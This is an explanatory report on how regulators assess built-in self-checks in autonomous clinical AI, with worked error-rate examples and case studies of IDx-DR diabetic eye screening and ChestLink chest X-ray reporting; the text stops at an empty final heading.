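# How regulators should treat built-in self-checking in autonomous clinical AI tools

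## What self-checking is and how medical devices are reviewed

Many clinical AI tools now check their own work. A self-check is any step in which a tool tests its own input, output, confidence or continuing performance and acts on the result. For example, an eye-screening camera may reject a blurred photograph, or a diagnostic program may withhold a finding with a doubtful score. Self-checks matter most in autonomous tools, whose results or actions reach the patient without a clinician reviewing them first. In these tools, the check replaces part of the clinician's review, so regulators have to decide what a maker must prove about it.

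Patients with heart failure, for example, may need four classes of drug, which clinicians introduce and increase over months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other laboratory values at each step. In major registries, only about 1 percent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the classes, according to a company statement in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). The company, Atman Health, is building an agent, an AI system that pursues a task through several steps, to adjust these drugs. A large language model reads the records and talks with patients by telephone and chat. A separate engine of fixed rules, with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria, makes the clinical decisions. The engine checks the patient against a list of exclusions before it proposes any drug, and it logs the logic and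 evidence behind each recommendation.

Before raising a patient's dose of spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise blood potassium, such an agent might look up the latest potassium result. If the result is above the permitted limit, the agent cancels the increase and alerts the clinic. If that check fails, a patient whose potassium is already too high gets the higher dose. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that a single wrong adjustment can put someone in the emergency department with elevated potassium, kidney injury or an arrhythmia.

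### Four jobs for a self-check

The potassium check has the simplest job, which is to release or withhold a single result. It can fail in two ways. It may miss a real error, and one patient bears the consequence. Or it may withhold sound results, and if it does so often enough, clinicians end up doing the work the tool was meant to take over, which makes the tool useless even if it never releases an error.

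Makers can also use a self-check to support a claim about accuracy. They count the outputs that the check flagged, treat the rest as correct and advertise the resulting percentage. This uses the check to measure accuracy, so the advertised percentage includes every error the check missed as a correct output.

A third use is to choose an update. The maker runs the same automated test on several candidate versions and ships the one with the best score. Suppose version A makes 200 errors, of which the test detects 180, while version B makes 250, of which it detects 100. The maker would ship version B because it has fewer detected errors, even though it makes more errors overall. The mistake affects more patients than one missed potassium value would, because every later patient gets version B. Updates are risky even without this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analyzed 3,140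 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 to software. In 192 of those, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect (FDA, *General Principles of Software Validation*, 2002).

Finally, a self-check can monitor a tool in use. Performance can slip because the patients change, because a hospital's data change, or because a supplier alters a general-purpose model inside the device. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators align their approaches, lists all three as risks. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), an article by FDA authors in the medical journal JAMA, calls for recurrent local monitoring after marketing to be central to the development of health AI. A self-check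 is hard to use for this monitoring. If a new kind of patient confuses the tool, it may confuse the check too, so errors could rise without more flags. A rise in flags could mean more errors or just sicker patients. Research offers limited help so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and found only 14 mainly concerned with whether an agent's behaviour stays acceptable over time.

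### Fixed rules, confidence thresholds and AI judges

How much anyone can trust a check depends largely on how it works. A fixed-rule check compares a value with a preset limit, such as a maximum dose. It always gives the same answer for the same input, and a cardiologist or regulator can read the rule. But it covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and it depends entirely on the data it receives. If a language model has pulled the wrong potassium value from a long record, even a correct rule can approve a dangerous dose.

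A confidence threshold uses a score that the tool attaches to its own output. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers instructed a language model reviewing patients' medicines to add a probability, from 0 to 1, that the patient needed an intervention. A maker could let such a tool act alone when the score is below 0.05 or above 0.95 and send all other cases to a pharmacist. This works if the scores are calibrated, so that of 100 patients with a score of 0.9, about 90 need an intervention. It doesn't catch confident mistakes, because a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 gets past any threshold loose enough to be practical.

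An AI judge is a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria, such as whether a summary mentions every allergy in the record. It can assess free text, where fixed rules are of little use. But someone must also establish the judge's own accuracy, and experiments have shown that AI judges miss clinical errors. A judge is most likely to miss the errors it shares with the tool, because two models trained on similar material may go wrong on the same cases. Atman's funder, the US federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), included this concern in its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026). The call also sought a supervisory agent, an AI system that watches a clinical agent in use and flags or blocks unsafe behaviour, and required developers to build and train it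 independently of the clinical agent.

One system can combine all three kinds. The Stanford University supervisory design that ARPA-H chose runs an outlier filter, then a screen of fixed rules, then an auditing agent for a deeper look.

### Verification, validation and who does the testing

Device engineers distinguish verification, which means showing that a device matches its specification, from validation, which means showing that it does what its users and patients need in its intended use. The FDA set out this distinction for software in its 2002 guidance, which is still in force for device software. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) replaced only the guidance's section on software used in manufacturing and quality systems.

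The potassium check shows how a device can pass verification and fail validation. Testers give the agent 1,000 records with potassium above the limit, and it blocks the dose increase in all 1,000, as specified. Later, the agent treats a patient whose last blood test is five months old and whose potassium has risen since. The rule works as written, but it uses the old value and allows the increase because nobody thought to specify that the test must be recent.

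AI developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they tune a model and pick the best variant, so a "validation accuracy" of 98 percent may have been measured on the same data used to develop the product. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA asked makers to avoid that usage in their submissions.

External validation means testing on patients, sites or periods that played no part in development. A second hospital may store potassium results in a different field, or treat older patients with weaker kidneys. IMDRF similarly describes the aim as checking performance beyond the training environment, but its example is only a dataset separate from the training data. A random tenth of the original hospital's records would meet that description, but testing on them would not show how the model performs at the second hospital. IMDRF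 also distinguishes external validation of a model from clinical evaluation of the whole device, which includes the users and the workflow. A model may predict well at five hospitals even if the device sends weekend alerts to an inbox that staff don't check until Monday.

There is little evidence of this kind for medical agents. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies and found that the evidence came mostly from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert panels. Atman plans a study in shadow mode, in which a tool runs on live cases but its outputs are not used in care. This is much closer to practice than a benchmark, but the study will take place at a single centre.

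An independent evaluation is done by people who neither built the tool nor chose the version under test. "Self-validation is extremely difficult," the FDA wrote in 2002, adding that an independent evaluation is always better when possible, especially for higher-risk uses. Recognizing that outside testers are not always feasible, the agency allowed a firm to use its own staff if they had no part in the design. Such staff know the product well, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. ARPA-H went further and hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to assess the agents it funds.

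A test is independent if someone other than the maker runs it, and external if it uses data from somewhere other than where the tool was developed. An outside laboratory that runs the tool on records from the hospital where the maker developed it meets only the first condition, and a maker that tests its own tool at ten new hospitals meets only the second. Either kind of test reveals little about the finished product if the testers examine its parts one at a time. Mirto and colleagues point out that failures in agents often arise from the way planning, memory, tools and users work together, and that the same starting point can lead to different sequences of action. For example, an agent whose components had all passed their tests might still respond to a blocked dose increase by proposing two smaller ones, each within the limit.

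### How the FDA reviews a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease, whatever technology it uses. For example, a program that transcribes clinical notes probably falls outside the FDA's authority, but if it starts to suggest diagnoses, the agency could regulate that function as a device (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, *FDA Oversight*, 2025). Makers must also state the conditions, patients and settings the device is for, known as its indications for use.

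Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. One condition is that the software lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). An autonomous tool that diagnoses or treats patients is very unlikely to qualify, because it acts without a professional reviewing its decisions first.

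The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I is low risk, and a tongue depressor belongs there. Class II is moderate and has so far taken in most AI devices. Class III is high risk and includes devices that sustain life. (A discussion paper from 2026 sketches a two-axis risk grid, but the three classes remain the law.) The class largely determines which of three routes to market a maker follows:

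- In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This is the commonest and least burdensome route, and it often requires no clinical trial.
- A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. If the FDA grants it, the agency defines the new type and sets special controls, which are requirements particular to that type.
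- Premarket approval is for class III devices and requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k), and the Congressional Research Service found no sign of a generative AI device among them. Atman is aiming for De Novo. Under the FDA's draft guidance, an AI device in 510(k) review may count as equivalent to a predicate without AI if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. An autonomous tool seems unlikely to meet the second condition if a clinician reads every output of the predicate and nobody reads the tool's.

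None of these routes normally includes a separate examination for a self-check. The check enters the file as a risk control. Makers of medical devices list the ways their product could cause harm, add controls to reduce each risk, and show that the benefits outweigh whatever risk remains. IMDRF names guardrails alongside human oversight as controls for devices that contain general-purpose models. The FDA, for its part, treats the validation of software as part of validating the whole device. So reviewers ordinarily judge the product with its checks switched on. (ARPA-H has something different in mind for its supervisory agent, which is to qualify with the FDA as a development tool in its own right.)

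This makes sense, since patients encounter the whole device and never the check alone. But a device can do well in a study simply because the tool made few errors, which leaves the check little to catch. A study of 500 outputs with an error rate of 2 percent contains about ten errors. If the check catches nine of the ten, its true sensitivity, meaning the share of the tool's errors that it catches, could be anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). IMDRF's nonbinding draft does recommend red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail, partly to validate its risk controls.

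### What a missed error does to 10,000 outputs

Sensitivity has a companion figure that matters more directly to patients. The passed-error rate is the share of outputs approved by the self-check that are nevertheless wrong:

passed-error rate = missed errors ÷ (missed errors + correct outputs released)

Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and assume at first that its self-check raises no falsealarms, so it holds back only wrong outputs. If the check catches 90 percent of the errors, it holds back 180 outputs and releases 9,820, of which 20 are wrong. The passed-error rate is 20 in 9,820, or 0.20 percent. If the check shares the tool's blind spots and catches only 40 percent of the errors, it holds back 80 outputs and releases 9,920, of which 120 are wrong. The passed-error rate is then 1.21 percent, almost six times as high.

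A maker could easily have the 40 percent check and believe it has the 90 percent one. Engineers often test a check on errors they planted, and it may well catch nine in ten of those. The tool's own errors are different because they cluster in cases that are hard for the tool, and those cases will tend to be hard for a check with similar training too. Multiplying the tool's 2 percent error rate by a 10 percent miss rate gives an uncaught error rate of 0.2 percent, but that figure is valid only if the miss rate was measured on the tool's real errors.

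The tool's own log is not enough to tell which check is better, because it records which outputs the check held and released but has no independent record of which were right. If neither check raised false alarms, the logs would differ, with 180 holds for the better check and 80 for the 40 percent check. But real checks do raise false alarms. If the 40 percent check also held 100 of the 9,800 correct outputs, about 1 percent, it would have 180 holds too, and the two logs would show the same totals.

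| Check | Held | Released | Wrong among released | Passed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 2.00% |
| Catches 90%, no false alarms | 180 | 9,820 | 20 | 0.20% |
| Catches 40%, no false alarms | 80 | 9,920 | 120 | 1.21% |
| Catches 40%, 100 false alarms | 180 | 9,820 | 120 | 1.22% |

Clinicians could review the 180 held outputs and find that only 80 were wrong. That would identify the false alarms but not the check's sensitivity, because 80 caught errors could be 40 percent of 200 errors or 90 percent of 89. Advertising an error rate based only on caught errors would also reward a poor check. For the tool that makes 200 errors, the maker would report a rate of 1.8 percent with the check that catches 90 percent and 0.8 percent with the one that catches 40 percent, so the worse check would make the tool look more accurate.

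The errors a check misses are among the released outputs. To find them, someone has to draw a random sample of those outputs and establish the truth from another source, such as a clinician's reading of the full record, a repeat test or the patient's later course. The sample has to be fairly large. In a sample of 100, reviewers would find no errors about 82 percent of the time under the 90 percent check, and about 29 percent of the time under the 40 percent check with its false alarms. In a sample of 1,000, they should expect about two errors under the first check and about twelve under the second.

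## Autonomous diabetic eye screening: a self-check tested inside the clinical trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorized its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes get eye examinations as often as recommended. The maker, IDx (now Digital Diagnostics), therefore built the tool for primary-care offices, which these patients visit anyway. Before authorization, outside experts checked its results against a better examination of the same eyes. They also examined patients for whom the software gave no result.

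### From photograph to referral

An operator photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc and once on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. A first algorithm then checks whether the four pictures show the right part of the retina and have adequate focus, colour and exposure. If they fail, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and tries again. In the main trial (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*), operators had three attempts. If all three failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and had three more. After a sixth failure, the software returned "insufficient quality" and no diagnosis.

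Pictures that pass go to a second algorithm. Separate detectors search for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another program combines their findings and reports whether more than mild retinopathy was detected. Patients with a positive result should see an eye-care professional, and the others should return for a later screening. No clinician reads the photographs before the primary-care doctor passes on the result.

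Unlike a confidence threshold, this self-check examines the image before the software produces a result. It can prevent a wrong diagnosis caused by a blurred image, but the software can still misread a sharp one.

### The trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary-care sites in the United States enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Partway through, the sites began seeking patients with poor blood-sugar control so that the sample would include enough people with the disease. The statisticians corrected for this change when calculating specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software cleared.

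At the same visit, professional photographers scanned the retina for swelling and took wide-angle stereo pictures covering more than twice the area that the software analyzed. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, a laboratory that has long graded retinal images for clinical trials, judged the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's results.

IDx paid for the trial, and the authors designed it with advice from the FDA. The evaluation wasn't fully independent by the definition used earlier, because IDx chose the version under test. But one contractor managed the data, and another locked the software before the first patient arrived, handled maintenance, and held the images and results in escrow. IDx couldn't tune the software during the trial or access the images and results until the database was final.

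For the trial to succeed, IDx had to show sensitivity above 75 percent and specificity above 77.5 percent. It had also set higher goals of 85 and 82.5 percent. The software found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its goals, and both estimates did. But the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the trial showed that true sensitivity was well above the required 75 percent, but not that it was above 85.

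Most of the missed cases were milder. The software detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but missed three of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset. Part of the gap arises because the experts in the laboratory study judged the same pictures as the software, so damage outside the frame didn't count as a miss. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial of a version for a handheld camera, which measured this effect directly. The same software had a sensitivity per eye of 97.3 percent when the Wisconsin readers saw only the handheld camera's pictures, and 79.6 percent when they had wide-angle photographs and scans.

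Of the 819 results in the 2017 trial that passed the quality check and had a reference diagnosis, 90 were wrong, a passed-error rate of 11 percent. Most of these errors were false alarms, which lead to unnecessary eye appointments. Of the 581 patients the software cleared, 25 (4.3 percent) had the disease. The software never diagnosed the patients it rejected, so the trial can't show how many further errors the check prevented, and the check's sensitivity is unknown.

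### Counting the patients who got no result

The software produced a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a reading-centre diagnosis, or 96.1 percent. The main accuracy figures leave out the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. If patients without a result go home, those ten are missed cases, and sensitivity falls from 173 in 198 (87.4 percent before adjustment) to 173 in 208 (83.2 percent). If they all see an eye doctor, the ten reach care and sensitivity rises to 183 in 208 (88.0 percent), but 23 people without the disease also see one, and specificity drops from 89.5 to 86.3 percent.

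Which count is right depends on what the clinic does next. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, contains a warning that clinics should always retest such patients immediately or refer them. (One passage in the summary gives 38 rejected patients instead of 33, but it also gives ten with the disease, so the sensitivities don't change.)

Because the trial had so few rejections, the choice of counting rule changed its sensitivity by only about five percentage points, but the choice matters far more where rejections are common. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR with ophthalmologists' examinations of 1,716 patients at a German diabetes hospital. The software rejected the pictures of 438 patients (25.5 percent), and staff couldn't obtain a full set for another 133. The table applies the same counting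 rules to both studies, using some patient counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | US trial | German hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a reference diagnosis | 852 | 1,716 |
| Patients with no result | 33 (3.9%) | 571 (33.3%) |
| Sensitivity, "no result" left out | 87.4% (173/198) | 90.2% (165/183) |
| Sensitivity, "no result" counted as missed | 83.2% (173/208) | 52.7% (165/313) |
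| Sensitivity, "no result" counted as referred | 88.0% (183/208) | 94.2% (295/313) |
| Specificity, "no result" left out | 89.5% (556/621) | 83.0% (798/962) |
| Specificity, "no result" counted as referred | 86.3% (556/644) | 56.9% (798/1,403) |

A maker could therefore truthfully describe the German results as a sensitivity of 53, 90 or 94 percent. Reaching a sensitivity of 94 percent requires 900 referrals, 571 of them for patients with no result. The hospital would still need about 48 percent fewer specialist examinations than if every patient had one.

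That figure also assumes that referred patients turn up. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Galindez, Wang and colleagues) found that 29.8 percent of patients with a positive screen at a New Orleans hospital didn't attend their eye appointment. If the same share of the German patients without a result stayed away, about 39 people with the disease would go unexamined, more than twice the 18 whom the software wrongly cleared. Some clinics build the referral into their routine. At Johns Hopkins, patients went on to the eye institute after either a positive or a non-diagnostic result. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) linked AI screening to more eye care visits by at-risk patients.

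Published accuracy figures often leave out patients without gradable images. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (2024) excluded 209 of 1,350 patients because IDx-DR had rejected their images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a Liberian study of another system, also evaluated only patients with gradable images.

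### Why rejection rates differ so much

The German hospital used no eye drops. In the US trial, 23.6 percent of patients needed them before the software could produce a result, so without drops roughly a quarter of the trial's patients would also have had no result. Unlike the trial's patients, the German patients were inpatients at a specialist centre, and some had already been treated for retinopathy, which puts those patients outside the use the FDA authorized.

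In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at 875 patients from the same hospital, over a period that overlaps with the larger study. Staff couldn't retake pictures once they had submitted them. One nurse failed to get any image from 15.8 percent of patients, another from 3.3 percent. The software rejected 46.9 percent of a medical student's image sets on the first day and none on the fourth, but 18.8 percent after a break of more than six months. Patients who got a result were 46 years old on average, while those whose images the software rejected were 61. Only 32 percent of patients with pupils narrower than 3 millimetres got a result. A clinic with many elderly patients should therefore expect more rejections than the trial had.

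Using the drops as a remedy has drawbacks. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided them because they can dangerously raise eye pressure in susceptible patients, and screening clinics have no ophthalmologist on hand. In Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues' *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026), staff at AEYE Health, whose competing product needs one picture per eye, argue that needing drops removes much of the benefit of screening in primary care. In three company trials with the same sequence of retakes and drops, their product gave results for about 99 percent of patients, and roughly nine in ten needed no drops.

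A low rejection rate can also mean that the check is too lax. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders in India found 50 eyes ungradable, many of them with cataracts. The AI's quality check caught about four. AEYE's trials offer some reassurance, because sensitivity against a reading centre was 92 to 93 percent. However, the trials had few diseased patients, so the confidence intervals reached down to about 80 percent. A check can also be too strict. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) found that the ARDA algorithm rejected 20.9 percent of images for retinopathy grading, while human graders rejected 13.1 percent.

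IDx-DR's check seems to fall between these two. Of all the images that Hunfeld and colleagues collected, IDx-DR rejected 5.1 percent that ophthalmologists could read and accepted 2.8 percent that they couldn't. So most of the images it rejected were ones that ophthalmologists couldn't read either.

A more direct test would have the software diagnose the images it rejected and count its mistakes. Poschkamp and colleagues did something similar with a second program, RetCAD, because it flags poor images but still scores them. Its accuracy rose with image quality, which supports the idea behind such checks.

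### What the FDA required

The FDA granted the De Novo request three months after IDx filed it, and set special controls that also apply to later devices of the same type. None of these controls mentions an automatic image-quality check, and they apply to one only indirectly. The maker must document how it manages failures of any software component that could lead to incorrect patient reports, and must test clinical performance under the expected conditions of use and "across the range of available device outcomes". A reviewer could read that phrase as covering "no result", but the controls set no limit on rejections and don't require the maker to provide the check's own error rate.

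The controls on operators are more specific. The maker must provide a training program in taking good pictures and test its effect on users' performance. IDx aimed for newly trained operators to get four adequate images from at least 80 percent of patients, and the FDA accepted the trial's 96 percent as proof. But IDx-DR's own quality check decided which images were adequate, so a laxer check would have made the training look better. The reading centre's separate diagnoses guard against this, since bad pictures that passed the check would probably have lowered the accuracy figures.

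The maker must also show how much results vary with the operator and the camera. IDx had three operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras. The result was the same every time for 23 of them and differed once for the remaining person.

The FDA required a protocol that defines how large a software change must be to potentially have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness. Under IDx's protocol, a change that large needs a new 510(k) submission before it goes on sale. The protocol doesn't include advance approval for any change. The FDA cleared a later version in 2022, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*.

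The special controls don't require makers to report rejection rates once the device is in use. If a clinic stopped using eye drops, the share of its patients who get no result could rise from 4 percent to 25 percent, and nothing in the controls would bring this to the FDA's attention. Injury reports are unlikely to reveal the problem either, because a patient who goes home without a result and loses vision years later may never connect the two. As of May 2026, FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* record for this device type listed one adverse event report, which concerned glaucoma and raised eye pressure.

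### How much applies to open-ended agents

Eye screening is easier to evaluate than an agent that adjusts heart-failure drugs. IDx-DR takes one kind of input and gives one of two answers, and a reading centre can check the answer using images taken on the same day. The heart-failure agent would choose among many actions over months of treatment, so a trial with 819 usable results could cover only a small part of its possible behaviour.

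Errors are also less dangerous in eye screening. The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly and a later screening may catch what the first one missed. A patient who wrongly gets more spironolactone may be in danger within days. IDx-DR can also send a rejected patient to an eye doctor at little risk, but an agent that withholds a dose increase leaves someone with heart failure undertreated. Accepting a sensitivity of 87 percent for eye screening therefore does not justify accepting it for a potassium check.

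IDx's trial methods apply to other clinical AI agents better than its results do. An outside contractor can lock an agent and keep its maker away from the results, although a maker that builds on another company's language model would need that company to freeze the model too. Ordinary clinic staff can operate the agent, and clinicians can establish the right decision for every patient in the trial, including those on whom the agent declined to act. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 patients, passes 300 to a clinician and makes 14 errors among the other 700. Its 2 percent error rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the 300 were treated in time. The number of patients passed to a clinician would also depend on the clinic. If the trial clinics could repeat a missing blood test the same day, a clinic that has to wait a week for one should expect the agent to pass on more patients.

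## Autonomous chest X-ray reporting in Europe: releasing only the results the software is sure of

IDx-DR gives a result for every patient whose photographs pass its quality check. ChestLink, a European program for chest X-rays, uses a confidence threshold as its self-check and gives a result only when it is highly confident that the film is normal. It then writes the final report, and no radiologist looks at the film. All other films go to a radiologist as usual.

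The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink in March 2022, which allowed it to sell the program in the European Union. IDx-DR had held FDA authorization for almost four years by then, although DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022) says no regulator had approved an autonomous diagnostic imaging AI before ChestLink. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for reporting only normal films. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings, and they know the patient's history, while the software has only the image. Films that any radiologist would call normal largely avoid both problems, and Oxipit says they make up as much as 80 percent of chest X-rays in primary care.

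ChestLink can only report "normal", so the error measures need a small adjustment. If we treat "normal" as its proposed report for every film, each abnormal film is an error. The sensitivity of the self-check is then the share of abnormal films that it holds back for a radiologist, and the passed-error rate is the share of released films that are abnormal.

### The Danish test

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) is an external evaluation published a year after the CE mark. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, identified the software as ChestLink. The study used consecutive frontal films of 1,529 adults, taken at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region in January 2020. According to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, two chest radiologists judged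 the films and a third settled disagreements, all without knowing the software's results.

The radiologists classed 1,100 films as abnormal, 617 of them critical, and 429 as normal. ChestLink held back 1,090 of the abnormal films, a sensitivity of 99.1 percent. It released 120 of the normal films (28 percent), or 7.8 percent of all the films. Radiologists would still have had to read more than 90 percent of the films.

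ChestLink therefore released 130 films, and ten of them were abnormal, a passed-error rate of 7.7 percent. Nine showed trivial findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was of a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. A CT scan five hours later showed pneumonia, which the hospital's own X-ray report had also missed. Plesner said in the press release that his group could not find a single major mistake by the software, yet the study's radiologists had classed this film as critical. One critical film in 130 is 0.8 percent, but with so few films the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent.

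The passed-error rate was high partly because 72 percent of the films were abnormal. In a clinic where 800 of every 1,000 films are normal, software that performed equally well would release about 224 normal films and two abnormal ones, a passed-error rate of 0.8 percent. A hospital can't use the rate from another hospital's study without adjusting it for its own patients.

Plesner and colleagues also compared ChestLink with the radiology reports written at the time, which had identified 72.3 percent of the abnormal films and 93.5 percent of the critical ones. This comparison favors the software, partly because a radiologist may see a worn spine and leave it out of the report. ChestLink also achieved its sensitivity by holding back 72 percent of the normal films as well, and a program that held back every film would have a sensitivity of 100 percent.

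### Moving the threshold

A second Danish study by Plesner's group, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), measured the effect of changing the threshold. It used another commercial program, outside its approved purpose, on 1,961 patients. That program estimates the probability of each of 85 findings. For the study, the vendor put the estimates on a common scale and took the highest as the film's overall score. Films scoring below the threshold could be reported as normal. Two radiologists, who did not see the scores, classed 1,231 films as having a finding worth reporting and 730 as having none.

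The table shows three settings. The counts of abnormal films released and the last two columns follow from the published percentages.

| Abnormal films held back | Normal films released | Abnormal films released | Share of all films released | Passed-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | about 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | about 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 | about 25 | 21% | 6.1% |

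Lowering the sensitivity setting from 99.9 to 99.0 percent releases 165 more normal films and about 11 more abnormal ones, or 15 normal films for each additional error. Lowering it again to 98.0 percent releases only about three more normal films for each additional error. A hospital short of radiologists might accept the first change and refuse the second. But a maker could describe all three settings as "at least 98 percent sensitive", even though the passed-error rate is about ten times as high at the loosest setting as at the strictest.

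The program's misses were also more serious than those in the radiology reports. When the researchers set it to miss as many abnormal films as the reports had, it missed 27 critical films and the reports missed 14. A radiologist graded the missed findings without knowing which were the program's. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists do better on dangerous cases because they take the patient's situation into account. He concludes that a program that issues normal reports on its own has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the standard of care. In this study, the program had to hold back at least 95.4 percent of abnormal films before its critical misses fell to the level of the reports. Even at 98.0 percent, it would have released as normal a 67-year-old woman's film with a tumour that resembled a harmless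 thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist had spotted the tumour and sent her for a CT scan.

The strictest setting is the hardest to verify. Its 99.9 percent is based on about one missed film among 1,231, and the researchers set the thresholds using the same films they used to measure performance. To show with 95 percent confidence that a program holds back at least 99.9 percent of abnormal films, a study would need to test it on about 3,000 new abnormal films with no misses. Published research rarely examines the scores behind such thresholds. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of general-purpose models adapted to medical images. Only ten reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty, and 173 had confirmed independent external validation.

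### Larger studies and a weaker reference standard

Three larger studies report lower rates of serious error, but they rely mainly on existing radiology reports to decide which films were abnormal. In *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022) ran ChestLink on 9,579 films from primary care in Oulu, Finland. One author worked for Oxipit, whose language software sorted the original reports into normal and abnormal. ChestLink classified 1,701 films as normal. After the team removed the language software's mistakes, 156 of those films had original reports that described them as abnormal. Two radiologists reread the 156 films and dismissed 147 of the findings as insignificant or overdiagnosed, which left nine errors. None was an emergency, but four might have been mild pneumonia.

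The rereading reduced the passed-error rate from about 9 percent to 0.5 percent. Much of this reduction is reasonable, since an old healed rib fracture doesn't change a patient's treatment. But the two radiologists reread only films that ChestLink had classified as normal, so they could remove errors from its record but had little chance to add any. The team checked the reports of the other released films but did not reread the images, so a film counted as a correct release if the original radiologist and ChestLink had both missed a tumour.

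In the Danish study, the ordinary hospital report had also missed the pneumonia and the findings in at least four of the nine trivial cases. Under the Finnish method, at least five of the ten Danish errors, including the only critical one, would therefore have counted as correct releases.

A study from Birmingham, England, compared ChestLink with 82,761 reports. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a preview of a conference talk, reports 426 disagreements among roughly 10,000 released films, 15 of them clinically significant. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, followed a different program, Annalise CXR, through a year of shadow deployment at five British hospital sites. The paper reports 31 clinically significant misses, or 0.05 percent of all 63,083 films. But the program called only 12,422 films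 normal, and the misses were 0.25 percent of those.

| Study | Program | Released as normal | Released films classed as abnormal | Judged critical or clinically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | ChestLink | 130 of 1,529 | 10 (7.7%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| Keski-Filppula and colleagues | ChestLink | 1,701 of 9,579 | 156 (9.2%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| Birmingham | ChestLink | about 10,000 of 82,761 | 426 (4%) | 15 (0.15%) |
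| Storey and colleagues | Annalise CXR | 12,422 of 63,083 | about 6% | 31 (0.25%) |

Only the first of these studies had experts reread every film. The others are large enough to measure rare errors, but they can find only those that a radiologist had already caught. A stronger design would have experts reread a large random sample of the released films, including those on which the program and the original report agreed.

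### From the certificate to the clinic

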